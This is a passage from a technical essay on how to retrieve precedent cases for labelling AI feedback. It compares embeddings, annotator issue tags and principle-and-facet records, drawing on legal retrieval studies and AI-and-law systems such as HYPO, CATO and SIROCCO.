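Many of the added examples came from another part of the same dataset as the test prompts, so the gain reflects how closely the library matched the prompts as much as its size. Showing more examples per prompt also raised the average score, from 0.632 with two to 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight. With no examples, the system scored 0.303, higher than the 0.235 it scored with four examples from the original, poorly matched library. On the other outside dataset, it also scored higher without examples (0.932) than with poorly matched ones (0.914). The figures come from separate tests, but they suggest that a labeller may do better with no precedents than with unsuitable ones.

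In another test, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The system then changed its answer for 99.49 per cent of the safe prompts, but for only 12.29 per cent of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. A model trained to use precedents may therefore follow nearly all incorrect precedents that label safe prompts as violations, but few that label unsafe prompts as safe.

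Unlike Chen and Zhang, the Meta team compared embeddings. A general retrieval embedding averaged 0.938, and one from a model trained on content moderation data averaged 0.912. Both scored 1.000 on undisguised prompts, so the difference came from how well they handled garbled text and is little evidence of which one would have ranked B above D. The task also used only user prompts, whereas feedback labelling requires judging the response as well.

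### When neighbours share a label

All these systems assume that texts with similar embeddings tend to deserve the same label. *Sentence Embeddings and High-speed Similarity Search for Fast Computer Assisted Annotation* (Westermann, Šavelka and colleagues, 2021) measured how often that holds for legal sentences. The paper presents a tool for labelling in bulk. An annotator labels one sentence, and the tool lists the most similar sentences from every document so that the annotator can label those too. For each sentence in three existing datasets, the paper counted how many of the sentence's 20 nearest neighbours had the same label.

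| Dataset | Random sentences (%) | Shared words (%) | Best embedding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US veterans' appeals decisions | 24 | 59 | 70 |
| US sentences that mention a vague statutory term | 45 | 70 | 73 |
| Indian Supreme Court judgments | 24 | 36 | 38 |

Results varied widely between labels, which the averages do not show. In the veterans' decisions, 94 per cent of the neighbours of a citation were also citations, but only 27 per cent of the neighbours of a reasoning sentence were reasoning. Citations have a recognisable form, with brackets, years and words like "See", while courts can phrase their reasoning in many ways. In the second dataset, the labels recorded how useful a sentence was for interpreting the statutory term. For sentences of no value, which mostly quoted the statute, 89 per cent of neighbours had the same label, compared with 33 per cent for sentences of high value.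 These shares depend partly on how common each label is, but they are consistent with embeddings working best when the label follows from the form of the text.

Westermann and colleagues did not test the tool with annotators, and embedding models have improved since. A labelling team can still easily copy their measurement by calculating the share of same-label neighbours separately for each principle in its repository. The share might be high for a principle against insults, but probably not for one about acting against professional advice, because the same words can appear in acceptable and violating items.

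### Why one changed fact barely moves the score

A simplified calculation shows how D can outrank B. Suppose an embedding kept a case's topic and its deciding features in separate parts of the vector, with the deciding features accounting for a share *w* of its squared length. For vectors of length 1, the cosine would then be

*s* = (1 − *w*)*t* + *wf*,

where *t* is the similarity of the two topics and *f* the similarity of their deciding features. D has the same topic as N, so *t* = 1, but its deciding features differ. B has N's deciding features, so *f* = 1, but concerns another drug. With *w* = 0.1, *f* = 0.3 for D and *t* = 0.76 for B, the formula gives D 0.93 and B 0.78, the scores in the table above.

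B ranks above D only if *w* is greater than (1 − *t*) / [(1 − *t*) + (1 − *f*)], using B's *t* and D's *f*. This threshold is 0.24/0.94, or about 0.26, so the deciding features would have to make up over a quarter of the vector, although they may occupy only a few words of the text.

Negation raises the required *w*. "My doctor has agreed to this" and "my doctor has not agreed to this" differ by one word and share a topic, so a model trained to place related texts together may give them similar vectors. If *f* were 0.8 for that pair, *w* would have to exceed 0.24/0.44, or more than half the vector. Real embeddings don't divide so neatly, and some models will handle negation better than others, so a team would have to measure the effect on pairs from its own repository.

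*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem with another simple model, in which each document is a set of *n* attributes, the query names one attribute, and every vector has *d* entries. The probability that an irrelevant document outscores a relevant one shrinks exponentially as *d*/*n* grows. So for a fixed vector size, a search for one fact is more likely to go wrong when documents contain more facts. A long exchange between a user and a model contains many facts, and perhaps only one or two of them are deciding features.

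### Which sets of cases one vector can retrieve

A more basic question is whether a single vector per text has enough room to represent every set of precedents a team might need. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit. Take *n* stored cases and require that every possible set of *k* cases be the top result for some query, with each member scoring at least 2γ above every case outside the set. Each set needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores forces those query vectors apart. Only so many well-separated vectors fit into *d* dimensions, which gives

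*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets of *k* cases.

For 10,000 cases, a window of five and γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 18 dimensions. The number needed in practice is higher. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, with no language involved, they needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents and *k* = 2, although the formula's minimum is only 4. Even so, their extrapolation suggests that 512 dimensions could handle every pair among about 500,000 documents. A labelling repository of ordinary size, with a small window, should be well below this limit.

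Existing models nonetheless failed a very easy test. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short profiles listing things a person likes, with 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each answered by exactly two profiles. The leading single-vector models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the right profiles among their first 100 results, while BM25, the word-matching formula, came close to a perfect score. But when the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms in a 46-profile version, BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, compared with 38.9 per cent for one of the embedding models. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports the same pattern on the full LIMIT set, with BM25 scoring highest and single-vector models scoring very poorly.

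Researchers disagree about the cause. Weller and colleagues blamed the number of dimensions, partly because training a model on similar examples hardly helped. S and colleagues replied that, without a required minimum gap between scores, vectors with 2*k* + 1 dimensions can represent any fixed collection in which each query has at most *k* right answers. For LIMIT that is five dimensions. They also found that training raised the share of right answers in the first ten results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and concluded that the models measured similarity in a way that did not match the task. The training results may differ because Weller and colleagues trained on attributes that never appeared in the test, while S and colleagues split the LIMIT data randomly into training and test sets.

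*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, October 2026) also suggests that a model with more dimensions would not, by itself, find B. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues kept the stored document vectors fixed in 20 retrieval datasets. For each query, they used the known answers to search for a vector that would rank the right documents first. Such vectors could retrieve at least 95 per cent of the right documents on nearly every dataset, while the query vectors that embedding models produced rarely retrieved more than 50 per cent and often less than 25. The 95 per cent figure may be so high partly because the search started from the answers and had hundreds of dimensions to adjust.

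Wikum and colleagues also prove that learning to place queries can be hard even when a small neural network could place them perfectly. In their constructed task, changing one keyword can completely change which documents are right, as when "waterproof insulated jacket" becomes "lightweight waterproof jacket". Any method that learns only from averages over the training data then needs exponentially many steps to do better than chance. Real principles may be much easier to learn than this artificial task, but when one feature decides a case, a small edit to the item can likewise change which precedents are right.

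Training an embedding model on a team's own precedents can also make it worse at other searches. After S and colleagues trained single-vector models on data like LIMIT, the models' results on MS MARCO, a standard web-search dataset, fell by more than 40 per cent. Retrieval may also get worse as the repository grows, which is a concern for teams that use write-back. When S and colleagues mixed a million web passages into a collection of scientific abstracts, the share of right answers in the first ten results dropped by roughly 20 per cent, an effect they call drowning. A labelling repository would grow more slowly, but its new cases would resemble the old ones more than the web passages resembled the abstracts.

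### Instructions, reasoning and several vectors

Newer retrievers may do more than match topics. Some accept an instruction along with the query, so a team could enter N and specify how the cases should be alike, for example by asking for cases in which a user acts against a professional's current advice. Weller and colleagues found that Promptriever, a model trained on varied instructions, did better on LIMIT than other single-vector models but was still far from solving the task. An instruction also changes only the new item's vector, not what the stored vectors record about a prescriber's consent.

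Finding relevant documents is harder when it requires reasoning. BRIGHT is a set of complex questions that often share few words with the documents that help to answer them, much as C shares few words with N. Wikum and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a large embedding model, on part of BRIGHT. It then retrieved 98.2 per cent of the right documents for the training questions but only 24.5 per cent for new ones. For a much smaller model, the figures were 95.7 and 14.8 per cent. Both were general-purpose models with limited extra training, so a retriever built for reasoning from the start might do better. Still, the gap shows that testing a retriever on the cases it trained on can greatly overstate how well it will handle new ones.

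Another approach keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment. Software matches each piece of the new item with the closest piece of a stored case and adds up the scores, so a short phrase no longer has to share one vector with the rest of the text. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that some ranking tasks require exponentially large single vectors but only moderately sized sets of vectors. On a benchmark based on that proof, training improved multi-vector models substantially and single-vector models only slightly. In Wikum and colleagues' test on LIMIT, a trained multi-vector model found 99.8 per cent of the right profiles for new queries, while Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 6.8 per cent.

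This advantage may not help with D. LIMIT tests whether a model can find a document that contains a particular attribute. D contains nearly everything in N, so almost every piece of N has a close match in D, and one contrary fact lowers the total score only slightly. Weller and colleagues also caution that few multi-vector models exist for tasks that need instructions or reasoning.

A language model that reads the candidates directly doesn't have to compress each text into vectors. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole 46-profile version of LIMIT, it answered all 1,000 queries correctly. This is one argument for re-ranking a short list, though a re-ranker can't recover a case that the first search missed.

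Near-copies are also difficult for other kinds of search. Bracher (2026), in *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, tested generative systems, in which a language model predicts the relevant documents itself. These systems put 92 and 99 per cent of the right LIMIT profiles in the first two results, compared with 86 per cent for BM25 and under 3 per cent for embeddings. When Bracher added simple "hard negatives", wrong answers that are easy to mistake for right ones, the figure fell to 51 per cent for the generative systems and 21 per cent for BM25. Hard negatives are the closest thing in this research to misleading analogies, and a labelling repository that covers a principle's borderline cases well will contain many of them.

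## Matching cases by annotators' issue tags

To match cases by issue tag, the team first lists the questions that cases can raise. A person or model then tags each case with the questions it raises, and software scores the similarity of two cases by the tags they share. The scoring is simple, so the results depend mostly on the list and on how consistently taggers apply it.

### From a tag list to a score

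American lawyers have used a very large tag list for over a century. In the 1890s West Publishing, which printed court decisions, began sorting points of law into what became the Key Number System. By Colorado Lawyer's count, it has over 450 topics and over 100,000 numbered subdivisions. *Teaching the Benefits and Limits of Human Classification and Machine Algorithms*, by the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart, describes how West's editors pick out a legal concept in a case, summarise it in a short note called a headnote, and link the headnote to a number on the list. Because the numbers attach to points of law, one case can have many.

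A labelling team needs a much shorter list. It could draft tags from its principles and from items labellers disagreed on, then write a definition and a borderline example for each tag. Two people could then tag the same batch independently. Where they differ, the team can clarify the definition or merge the tags. Taggers then work through the repository, and every new item needs tags before the team can search for precedents.

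A common score is Jaccard overlap, the number of tags two cases share divided by the number of tags that at least one of them has. If *T*_x and *T*_c are the tag sets of the new item and a stored case,

*J*(*x*, *c*) = |*T*_x ∩ *T*_c| / |*T*_x ∪ *T*_c|.

In the running example, N, the antidepressant case, has the tags {medication, stopping treatment}.

| Case | Tags | Jaccard overlap with N | Label |
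|---|---|---|---|
| B: the same as N, but with a heart drug | medication, stopping treatment | 2/2 = 1 | Violation |
| D: the prescriber agreed and the response refers back to them | medication, stopping treatment | 2/2 = 1 | Acceptable |
| A: side effects of the antidepressant | medication, side effects | 1/3 | Acceptable |
| C: removing a wall against an engineer's warning | building work, safety warning | 0/4 = 0 | Violation |

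B ranked third by embedding but now ties for first, because the tag list doesn't record which drug the user takes. At *k* = 2 the labeller sees both B and D, which provides a useful contrast. At *k* = 1 the labeller sees only one precedent, and its label depends on how the software breaks ties. C scores 0 even though it raises the same question about professional advice, because no tag covers that question.

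Ties become a bigger problem as the repository grows. If 150 stored cases carry exactly N's two tags, all 150 score 1, so tag overlap can't determine which five to show. Tags then work only as a filter, and the team needs another criterion, such as an embedding score or decision date, to rank the remaining cases.

### Giving rare tags more weight

Jaccard overlap counts every shared tag equally, although sharing a tag that a fifth of the repository carries tells a labeller little. Li and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they used shared law articles to gather candidate cases for LeCaRDv2. Their inverse provision frequency gives an article more weight the fewer cases contain it. With tags in place of law articles, the weight of tag *t* is

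*w*(*t*) = log(|*R*| / *n*_t),

where |*R*| is the number of cases in the repository and *n*_t the number that carry the tag. The similarity of two cases is the sum of the weights of all the tags they share.

Suppose the repository holds 10,000 cases, of which 2,000 carry "medication" and 200 carry "stopping treatment". With natural logarithms, the weights are log 5 = 1.61 and log 50 = 3.91. B and D each score 5.52 against N, and A scores 1.61. The weighting helps with a fifth case, E, tagged {stopping treatment, physiotherapy}, in which a user wants to abandon physiotherapy. A and E tie at 1/3 on Jaccard overlap, but with rarity weights E scores 3.91 to A's 1.61. B and D still tie, and no weights can separate them as long as their tags are identical.

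A plain sum also leaves out tags that only one case has, so a case with ten tags can match N as well as B does. Dividing the sum by the total weight of the tags on either case corrects this.

Li and colleagues extracted the articles from the text of the judgments by pattern matching rather than relying on annotators. They did not report how well the measure retrieves cases by itself. A pending case has no such articles yet, just as N has no label to base its tags on.

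### How tagging errors multiply

Two cases match on a tag only if the tagger applied it to both. Suppose taggers apply a fitting tag 80 per cent of the time, and errors on different cases are independent. Then only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of the pairs that should share the tag will share it. If a pair should share two tags, and those errors are independent too, both tags match only 41 per cent of the time. A team that checks its taggers one case at a time will find the 80 per cent rate and may not realise how many precedents the search misses.

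Tagging errors are rarely independent, though. If a tagger always gives one kind of case the same wrong tag, those cases still match each other. But they match less well with cases of the same kind that another tagger tagged correctly, or that the same tagger handled before changing habits.

### Hand-made indexes against algorithms

Mart's *The Relevance of Results Generated by Human Indexing and Computer Algorithms* (2010) compared West's hand-assigned numbers with the classification that LexisNexis built, mainly by algorithm, from 1999. She used ten pairs of headnotes, each pair consisting of one West and one Lexis headnote that stated the same point from the same case. She wrote down what would count as relevant before reading and scoring the retrieved cases, according to Gallagher Law Library's *Harvesting Relevant Cases on Lexis and Westlaw* (2010). West's results tended to contain a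 higher share of relevant cases, but in every comparison the Lexis headnote also led to relevant cases that the West headnote missed.

*The Case for Curation* (Mart, 2013) extended the comparison from a small sample of ten pairs to matching headnotes from ninety important federal and state cases, and again found an advantage for the human classification. Mart's teaching chapter gives figures from a 2012 version of the study, which it describes as covering a hundred cases. In that version, 62 per cent of the cases found through key numbers were relevant, compared with 48 per cent of those found through Lexis's "More Like This Headnote" function.

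The 14-point lead is respectable, but it was over a 2012 algorithm, so it doesn't show whether tags would beat a current embedding model. The 62 per cent is more sobering because, even with attorney editors and tens of thousands of categories, more than a third of the cases filed under the same number were not relevant to the point Mart was searching for.

Mart also cites a much larger gap. BNA, a legal publisher, had law students answer research questions in one of its publications, half with the index and half by searching the full text. They succeeded 86 per cent of the time with the index and 23 per cent with text search. BNA made the index and had an interest in the result, and the students were looking up answers rather than choosing precedents.

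### Tags chosen with the outcome in view

Mart's studies test whether tags lead to relevant cases. There is also a risk that taggers who know how a case ended will choose the tag to fit the outcome. *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database* (Harvey and Woodruff, 2013) tests for this bias in a dataset that political scientists use to study whether rulings are liberal or conservative. Coders assign each case an issue, which then determines which side's victory counts as liberal.

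The choice of issue can reverse whether a ruling counts as liberal or conservative, according to the political science site Good Authority's account of an earlier draft. *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969) concerned a joint operating agreement between two newspapers. A ruling for the newspapers counts as liberal if the case is coded as a First Amendment issue, but conservative if it is coded as antitrust. Both codes fit, so a coder who expects liberal rulings from a particular court can make the case confirm that expectation by choosing the issue.

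Harvey and Woodruff found that, in a sample of generally comparable cases, the issue codes depended on the outcome and the known preferences of the deciding court, in the direction that confirmation bias would predict. They also found that the resulting data overstated how much the judges' preferences affected outcomes.

The same mistake can happen in feedback labelling when one person labels and tags a case in the same sitting. A labeller who has just marked D "acceptable" may think of it as ordinary medical information and leave off the tag "stopping treatment". N's search then no longer returns D, which looks like an improvement. But if labellers do this regularly, nearly every case still tagged "stopping treatment" will be a violation, and the search for the next user whose prescriber has agreed will return almost only violations. The tagger should therefore not see the label. A team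 can also have someone retag a sample without seeing the labels, then check whether the original tags differ from the new ones more often for one label than for the other.

Coders' priorities can affect how they tag a case, even when its outcome doesn't. The coder of the Supreme Court Database's older cases explains in the notes that issues involving women and Native Americans took precedence "because of current concerns". Users can account for this choice because it is documented.

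### Language models as taggers

Tagging by hand is slow, but language models can now do it cheaply. In *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026) used one to code about 440,000 published opinions of the US federal appeals courts for issues, parties and outcomes. This took a week and cost about $3,000, less than a cent per opinion. The model was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2025. It first assigned each opinion to one of eight broad issue areas, then, with a prompt written for that area, assigned one of more than 200 narrower codes.

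Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec checked the model's output against roughly 23,000 hand-coded opinions from an older database. The model matched the broad area 90.2 per cent of the time and the narrow code 54.1 per cent of the time. Some of the narrow codes are nearly identical, and others had only a handful of cases to test. If each case had a 54.1 per cent chance of getting the right code and errors were independent, both cases in a pair would be coded correctly only about 29 per cent of the time.

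The average for broad areas also hides large differences between them:

| Broad area | Hand-coded cases (approx.) | Model gave the same area (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 11,300 | 94 |
| Criminal | 6,100 | 98 |
| Civil rights | 2,200 | 89 |
| Labor | 1,700 | 77 |
| Miscellaneous | 650 | 30 |
| First Amendment | 420 | 58 |
| Due process | 260 | 40 |
| Privacy | 55 | 16 |

Rarity weighting works badly with this pattern. On these counts, "due process" would get a weight of about 4.5 and "economic" about 0.7, so the score would depend most on tags that the model often gets wrong. The model tagged 28 of the 55 privacy cases as civil rights. Those 28 would still match one another, but they would be hard to pick out from the roughly 2,600 cases with the same tag.

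When the model disagrees with the hand coding, the model isn't always wrong. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec also compared both with the federal courts' administrative records. On the issue areas of civil cases, the model agreed with the records 87.0 per cent of the time and the human coders 85.6 per cent. On appeals from government agencies, the model agreed only 57.2 per cent of the time, against 83.2 per cent for the human coders, because it tended to tag the underlying claim, such as a labour dispute, where the records used the regulatory setting. Either reading is defensible, so a clearer rule in the codebook might help more than a better model.

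The older database also included 250 cases that several people had coded. For narrow issue codes, its documentation reports a Goodman–Kruskal gamma of 0.95 between human coders, compared with 0.78 between the model and the hand coding. Gamma is

γ = (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*),

where *P* counts the pairs of cases that two coders put in the same order by code number, and *Q* the pairs they put in opposite orders. The order of issue codes is only the numbering of the list. Two coders who choose neighbouring codes lose almost nothing on gamma, but tag matching would treat the codes as different. The 0.95 therefore doesn't reveal how often people chose exactly the same narrow tag, which is the figure a labelling team would need. The way the 250 cases were selected is also undocumented.

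Running the same model through different hosting services changed overall accuracy by no more than two or three points, but on any one variable, such as the broad issue area, the runs gave the same answer for only 80 to 85 per cent of cases. Political scientists who need totals can accept this disagreement. In retrieval, however, N and B could get different tags because the team processed them on different systems, so it is worth tagging new items and the repository with the same setup.

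Other results also suggest that accuracy depends on the task. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (2024), Tseng, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with experts 82.2 per cent of the time on whether a contract contained a given kind of clause, but only 44.4 per cent of the time on which of seven functions a passage in a court decision served. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec cite a 2025 study by Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski in which a DeepSeek model sorted Supreme Court opinions into 15 issue areas with about 80 per cent accuracy. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but in spot checks on samples of about 1,000 cases, Qwen3-235B performed comparably to the newer GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec credit the design of the task more than the choice of model. They asked for facts, such as who appealed and who won, and kept the words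 "liberal" and "conservative" out of the prompts because, in testing, the model sometimes followed its own assumptions instead of the codebook.

These figures are probably better than a model would achieve on labelled items. A judge usually names the issues and then resolves them, and the model had the whole opinion as input. N is a request and a response, with no paragraph explaining what is at stake. On the other hand, a team's list might have 30 tags where the appeals courts' codebook has over 200, which may make tagging N easier.

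### Several issues, missing issues and revised lists

About 15 per cent of the hand-coded appeals cases had two issues of equal importance. The model gave only one issue per case, and Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec counted it as correct if it matched either. This is a fair test of accuracy, but a one-tag rule would damage retrieval. If two cases raise the same two issues and the tagger picks one at random for each, their tags match only half the time. The Supreme Court Database allows a second issue only when the coder can't readily prefer one, and few of its records have a second. Shapiro recoded a random sample of recent Supreme Court cases in *Coding Complexity* and found that the database omits significant information about law and doctrine.

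Allowing several tags also lets irrelevant ones lower the overlap between similar cases. Suppose N came from a long conversation that also covered diet and insurance, and the tagger added a tag for each. B's overlap with N would fall from 1 to 2/4, although nothing relevant to the principle had changed. West's practice of numbering each point of law suggests tagging each issue in an item separately and searching for precedents on one issue at a time.

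A list also has no tag for a problem its designers never met. The legal scholar Robert Berring, whom Mart quotes, complained that in West's system "new ideas and theories are classified back into existing categories". The system split civil rights law and feminist jurisprudence among older headings, and Mart adds that it did the same to computer law and online privacy. A labelling team that wrote its tags for chat answers would have the same problem with the first items in which a model deletes a user's files. A tagger who must choose from the list will pick the nearest tag, and the item will then seem to have good precedents. An "other" tag with a short written explanation is more accurate, provided the software leaves the tag out of the similarity score, because otherwise any two cases tagged only "other" would match perfectly.

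Adding or splitting tags later means reviewing old cases. West's editors reclassified over 300,000 headnotes and created two new topics in one revision, according to Criminal Law Library Blog's *West Announces Changes to the Topic and Key Number System*. LLRX's *KeySearch, West's Key Number System, and Lexis' Search Advisor* (2001) calls wholesale reclassification a huge logistical challenge, partly because printed volumes can't change and readers need cross-references between old and new topics. A digital repository can still hold a mixture of old and new tags, even though it has no printed volumes.

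That mixture can do more harm than leaving the list alone. Suppose the team notices that B and D always tie and splits "stopping treatment" into "stopping with agreement" and "stopping against advice". N arrives after the change and gets {medication, stopping against advice}. Until someone retags the old cases, B shares one of three tags with N and scores 1/3, the same as D and A, so it drops from a joint first match to one of many weak ones. After retagging, B scores 1 and D stays at 1/3, as the team intended. The team must also expect more errors with the finer tags, and revising the tags can change later labels by changing which precedents are retrieved.

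### What readable tags allow

Despite these faults, a labeller can read a tag. If the screen shows D with the note "shared tags: medication, stopping treatment", the labeller knows why D was retrieved and can see that neither tag concerns the prescriber's agreement.

A labeller can also contest a tag. If they object that D belongs under "stopping with agreement", a reviewer can check the case against the written definition and change one entry, and every later search will use the correction. Changing how an embedding model places D would mean retraining the model or adding a special rule. But nobody can object to the tags on a case that the search doesn't return, so a team needs to retag random samples as well as respond to complaints.

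To understand a tag, a labeller also has to know how the list divides the subject. Stephen Marx, a critic of legal indexes whom Mart quotes, objected in 1970 that users have to fit their thinking to the designers' classifications. A labeller who thinks of N as a question about mental health may wonder why the search returned a case about a heart drug. Letting labellers open a definition from the tag would help, as would recording which tags they question most often.

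Tags let the team audit the definition of similarity before it affects any label, by counting the past labels under each combination of tags. If 95 per cent of the cases tagged {medication, stopping treatment} are violations, the tags nearly determine the label, though someone should still check that outcomes didn't influence the tagging. If the split is 60 to 40, as it might be if the repository holds many cases like B and D, either the cases differ in a deciding feature that has no tag or labellers have been inconsistent. Reading ten violations and ten non-violations should show which.

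## Matching cases by principle and facet

The tags in the running example record that N is about stopping medication, but not the facts that make it a violation: the user is acting against a prescription, and the response never mentions the prescriber. To match cases on facts like these, a team can write a short record for each case, listing the principle the case involves, whether the response meets or breaches it, and the facts that make it so. Software then compares the records facet by facet.

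### What goes in the record

For the principle about professional advice, the record might have four yes-or-no facets:

| Facet | N | B | C | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle engaged: a professional has advised on what the user plans to do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The plan opposes that advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The response leaves the professional out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
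| Serious harm is possible, with nobody qualified overseeing the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A gets "no" throughout because its user only wants information about side effects and isn't planning anything.

The record should also quote the passage behind each answer, so that a reviewer can check the answer. It should include the outcome (whether the response met or breached the principle), but, as before, the similarity score should not use it.

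Tversky's contrast model can score such records. The score is θ*f*(*X* ∩ *Y*) − α*f*(*X* \ *Y*) − β*f*(*Y* \ *X*), where *X* is the new item's facets, *Y* is a stored case's facets, and *f* adds up the facets' weights. With every weight set to 1, B and C score 4. D shares one facet with N and lacks three, so it scores 1 − 3 = −2, and A scores −4. At *k* = 2, the labeller sees B and C, both violations. Embeddings returned D and A from the same four cases, and tags returned B and D. The example favours the method, though, because its facets include exactly the facts that decide N.

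Under the formula, a facet absent from both responses adds nothing to their similarity score. Two responses that both refer the user back to a professional get no points for it, because "leaves the professional out" is false for both. The team can fix this by adding "refers the user back" as a separate facet. But then one difference between N and D counts for two points, one for the omission that only N has and one for the referral that only D has. Giving each of the paired facets half a point avoids counting the difference twice.

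### Facts that favour one side

The contrast model also counts every unshared fact as a difference, whichever label the fact favours. Suppose the repository holds two more violations, F and G, that share all four facets with N. In F, the response ended with a stock line about seeing a doctor, and the labellers decided this wasn't enough to point the user back. In G, the user was fifteen. F and G each have one recorded fact that N lacks, so both score 4 − 1 = 3.

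F is the better precedent. If a response with a closing line was a violation, then N's response, which doesn't even have one, should be a violation too. G is a weaker precedent because the labellers may have been stricter because a child was involved.

Researchers in AI and law have already worked out this kind of comparison. In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley, working with Edwina Rissland, built HYPO, a program that used past cases to argue disputes over trade secrets. HYPO compared cases on "dimensions", such as how many outsiders the company had told its secret, each of which could strengthen or weaken one side's position by degrees. In the 1990s, Vincent Aleven developed CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases. CATO replaced the dimensions with factors that were either present or absent, each favouring one side.

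CATO's factors allow simple comparisons between cases. For example, in a past case, a company kept its design under tight security but revealed it to the defendant during negotiations, and the company won. In a new case, the company has the same security, revealed nothing in negotiations, and has a signed confidentiality agreement. The new case has every fact that helped the company in the past case, lacks the one that hurt it, and adds another in the company's favour. The past win therefore supports the new claim *a fortiori* (with even greater force).

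In sets, let *S*(*c*) be the facts that supported the outcome of past case *c*, and *O*(*c*) the facts that opposed it. Let *S*(*x*) and *O*(*x*) be the facts in the new item that support and oppose that same outcome. The past outcome carries over *a fortiori* if

*S*(*c*) ⊆ *S*(*x*) and *O*(*x*) ⊆ *O*(*c*).

F passes this test for N. G fails because the user's age supported the outcome in G and is missing from N. D also fails, since N has neither the prescriber's agreement nor the referral that made D acceptable. B passes, but only because the list has no facet for how dangerous it is to stop the drug. If stopping the heart drug is riskier than stopping the antidepressant, adding a HYPO-style dimension for that danger would make B fail too.

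Unlike the contrast model, the test doesn't require anyone to choose weights, which is an advantage. But it is often inconclusive, because in many pairs one case is stronger in some respects and weaker in others. It also uses the past label, so a team should run it after ranking, to help the labeller.

HYPO also ranked cases without weights. It placed one case above another if the first had everything in common with the new problem that the second had, and more. It then picked the best cases for each side and generated an argument, a counterargument and a rebuttal. For N, the best case on the "acceptable" side is D, which the labeller would see alongside the facts that distinguish it from N.

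### Principles defined by how people applied them

HYPO and CATO worked within one area of law, using a list of factors written for that area. A labelling team usually has several principles, each stated in general terms, and needs a way to connect them to the facts of a case. SIROCCO, a retrieval program for engineering ethics, drew these connections from past decisions.

McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argued that nobody can define such principles precisely enough to apply them by deduction. But when experts explain a decision, they often tie a principle to particular facts of the case. Together, many such explanations define the principle *extensionally*, by its instances. For a labelling team, the instances would be notes such as "the stock closing line did not count as pointing the user back".

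People described each case for SIROCCO in a restricted language of actions and events. Given a new case in that form, the program looked for past cases with a similar structure and suggested principles and precedents that might be relevant.

To test the value of the expert explanations, McLaren compared the full program with a version that lacked the information about how experts had applied the principles. The full program predicted the relevant principles and cases better than that version, and better than a program that searched the full text of the cases. An earlier paper, McLaren and Ashley (2000), *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, reported the same advantage over competing approaches, after a study of hundreds of ethics opinions.

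The comparison with the stripped-down version is the more useful result today, because it doesn't depend on how good text search was in 2003. The same program did worse without one kind of information, which shows directly that the information helps. This result applies to labelling only if the team has such information, and most past labels come without reasons. A team could start collecting it by asking labellers to mark the fact they relied on and the words of the principle they applied it to.

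SIROCCO's developers also found that retrieving the best available match could be worse than retrieving nothing. *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows* (McLaren and Ashley, 2001) argues that a case-based reasoning (CBR) system must check whether its best match is close enough to justify any advice. McLaren and Ashley gave SIROCCO three rules for deciding when to report that it had no suitable codes or cases to suggest, and its advice improved overall. Facet scores make a similar check possible. If D were the closest case in the repository, its score of −2 would show that it differed from N in more facets than it shared, which the cosine of 0.93 did not show.

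### Who chooses the facets

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed building a collection of judged cases from a few real questions that people might put to an AI system. Experts name the "key dimensions" that affect which responses would be appropriate, a language model writes new cases that vary along those dimensions, and members of the public judge the responses.

They demonstrated the first steps using legal advice as the example. They collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum, and held six online workshops with 20 legal experts from the United States and Britain, two of them law students. The experts considered five ways an AI system might respond: warning that the question violates policy, declining and recommending a professional, giving general advice, giving a specific answer with facts, or asking a follow-up question. For each response, the experts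 explained which facts would make it appropriate.

One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data. The experts wanted to know where the company operated, what data it collected, whether any users were minors, what the terms of service said, and whether advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then varied the last detail across three versions, in which the advertisers collected no data, collected it independently, or collected it and shared it with the company.

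A team could use such variations to test a facet list. If people judge the three versions alike, the advertisers' conduct probably isn't a deciding feature for that question. If they judge them differently, the record needs a facet for that conduct. The published versions aren't suitable for this test because GPT-4 also reworded the rest of the question each time. A team should change one fact and leave every other word alone. This would also produce pairs like N and D for checking its retrieval system.

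The experts' facets also vary in how widely they apply. Whether a user is a minor could matter in thousands of cases, while advertisers' data practices matter in few. A record with a slot for every facet the experts mention would be mostly empty, so it seems better to keep a short common list and add a few facets for each principle. Feng and colleagues offered a process and worked examples but didn't test whether the facets improved retrieval or labels, so their work supports the facets only as a plausible starting point.

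### Extracting the records with language models

Detailed case records used to be too expensive to produce for large collections. *A Case-Based Approach to Intelligent Information Retrieval*, from the research group behind HYPO, noted that few case-based systems held more than 1,000 cases, and that the larger ones described each case in simple terms. Language models can now produce detailed records, and several recent legal search systems use them for this.

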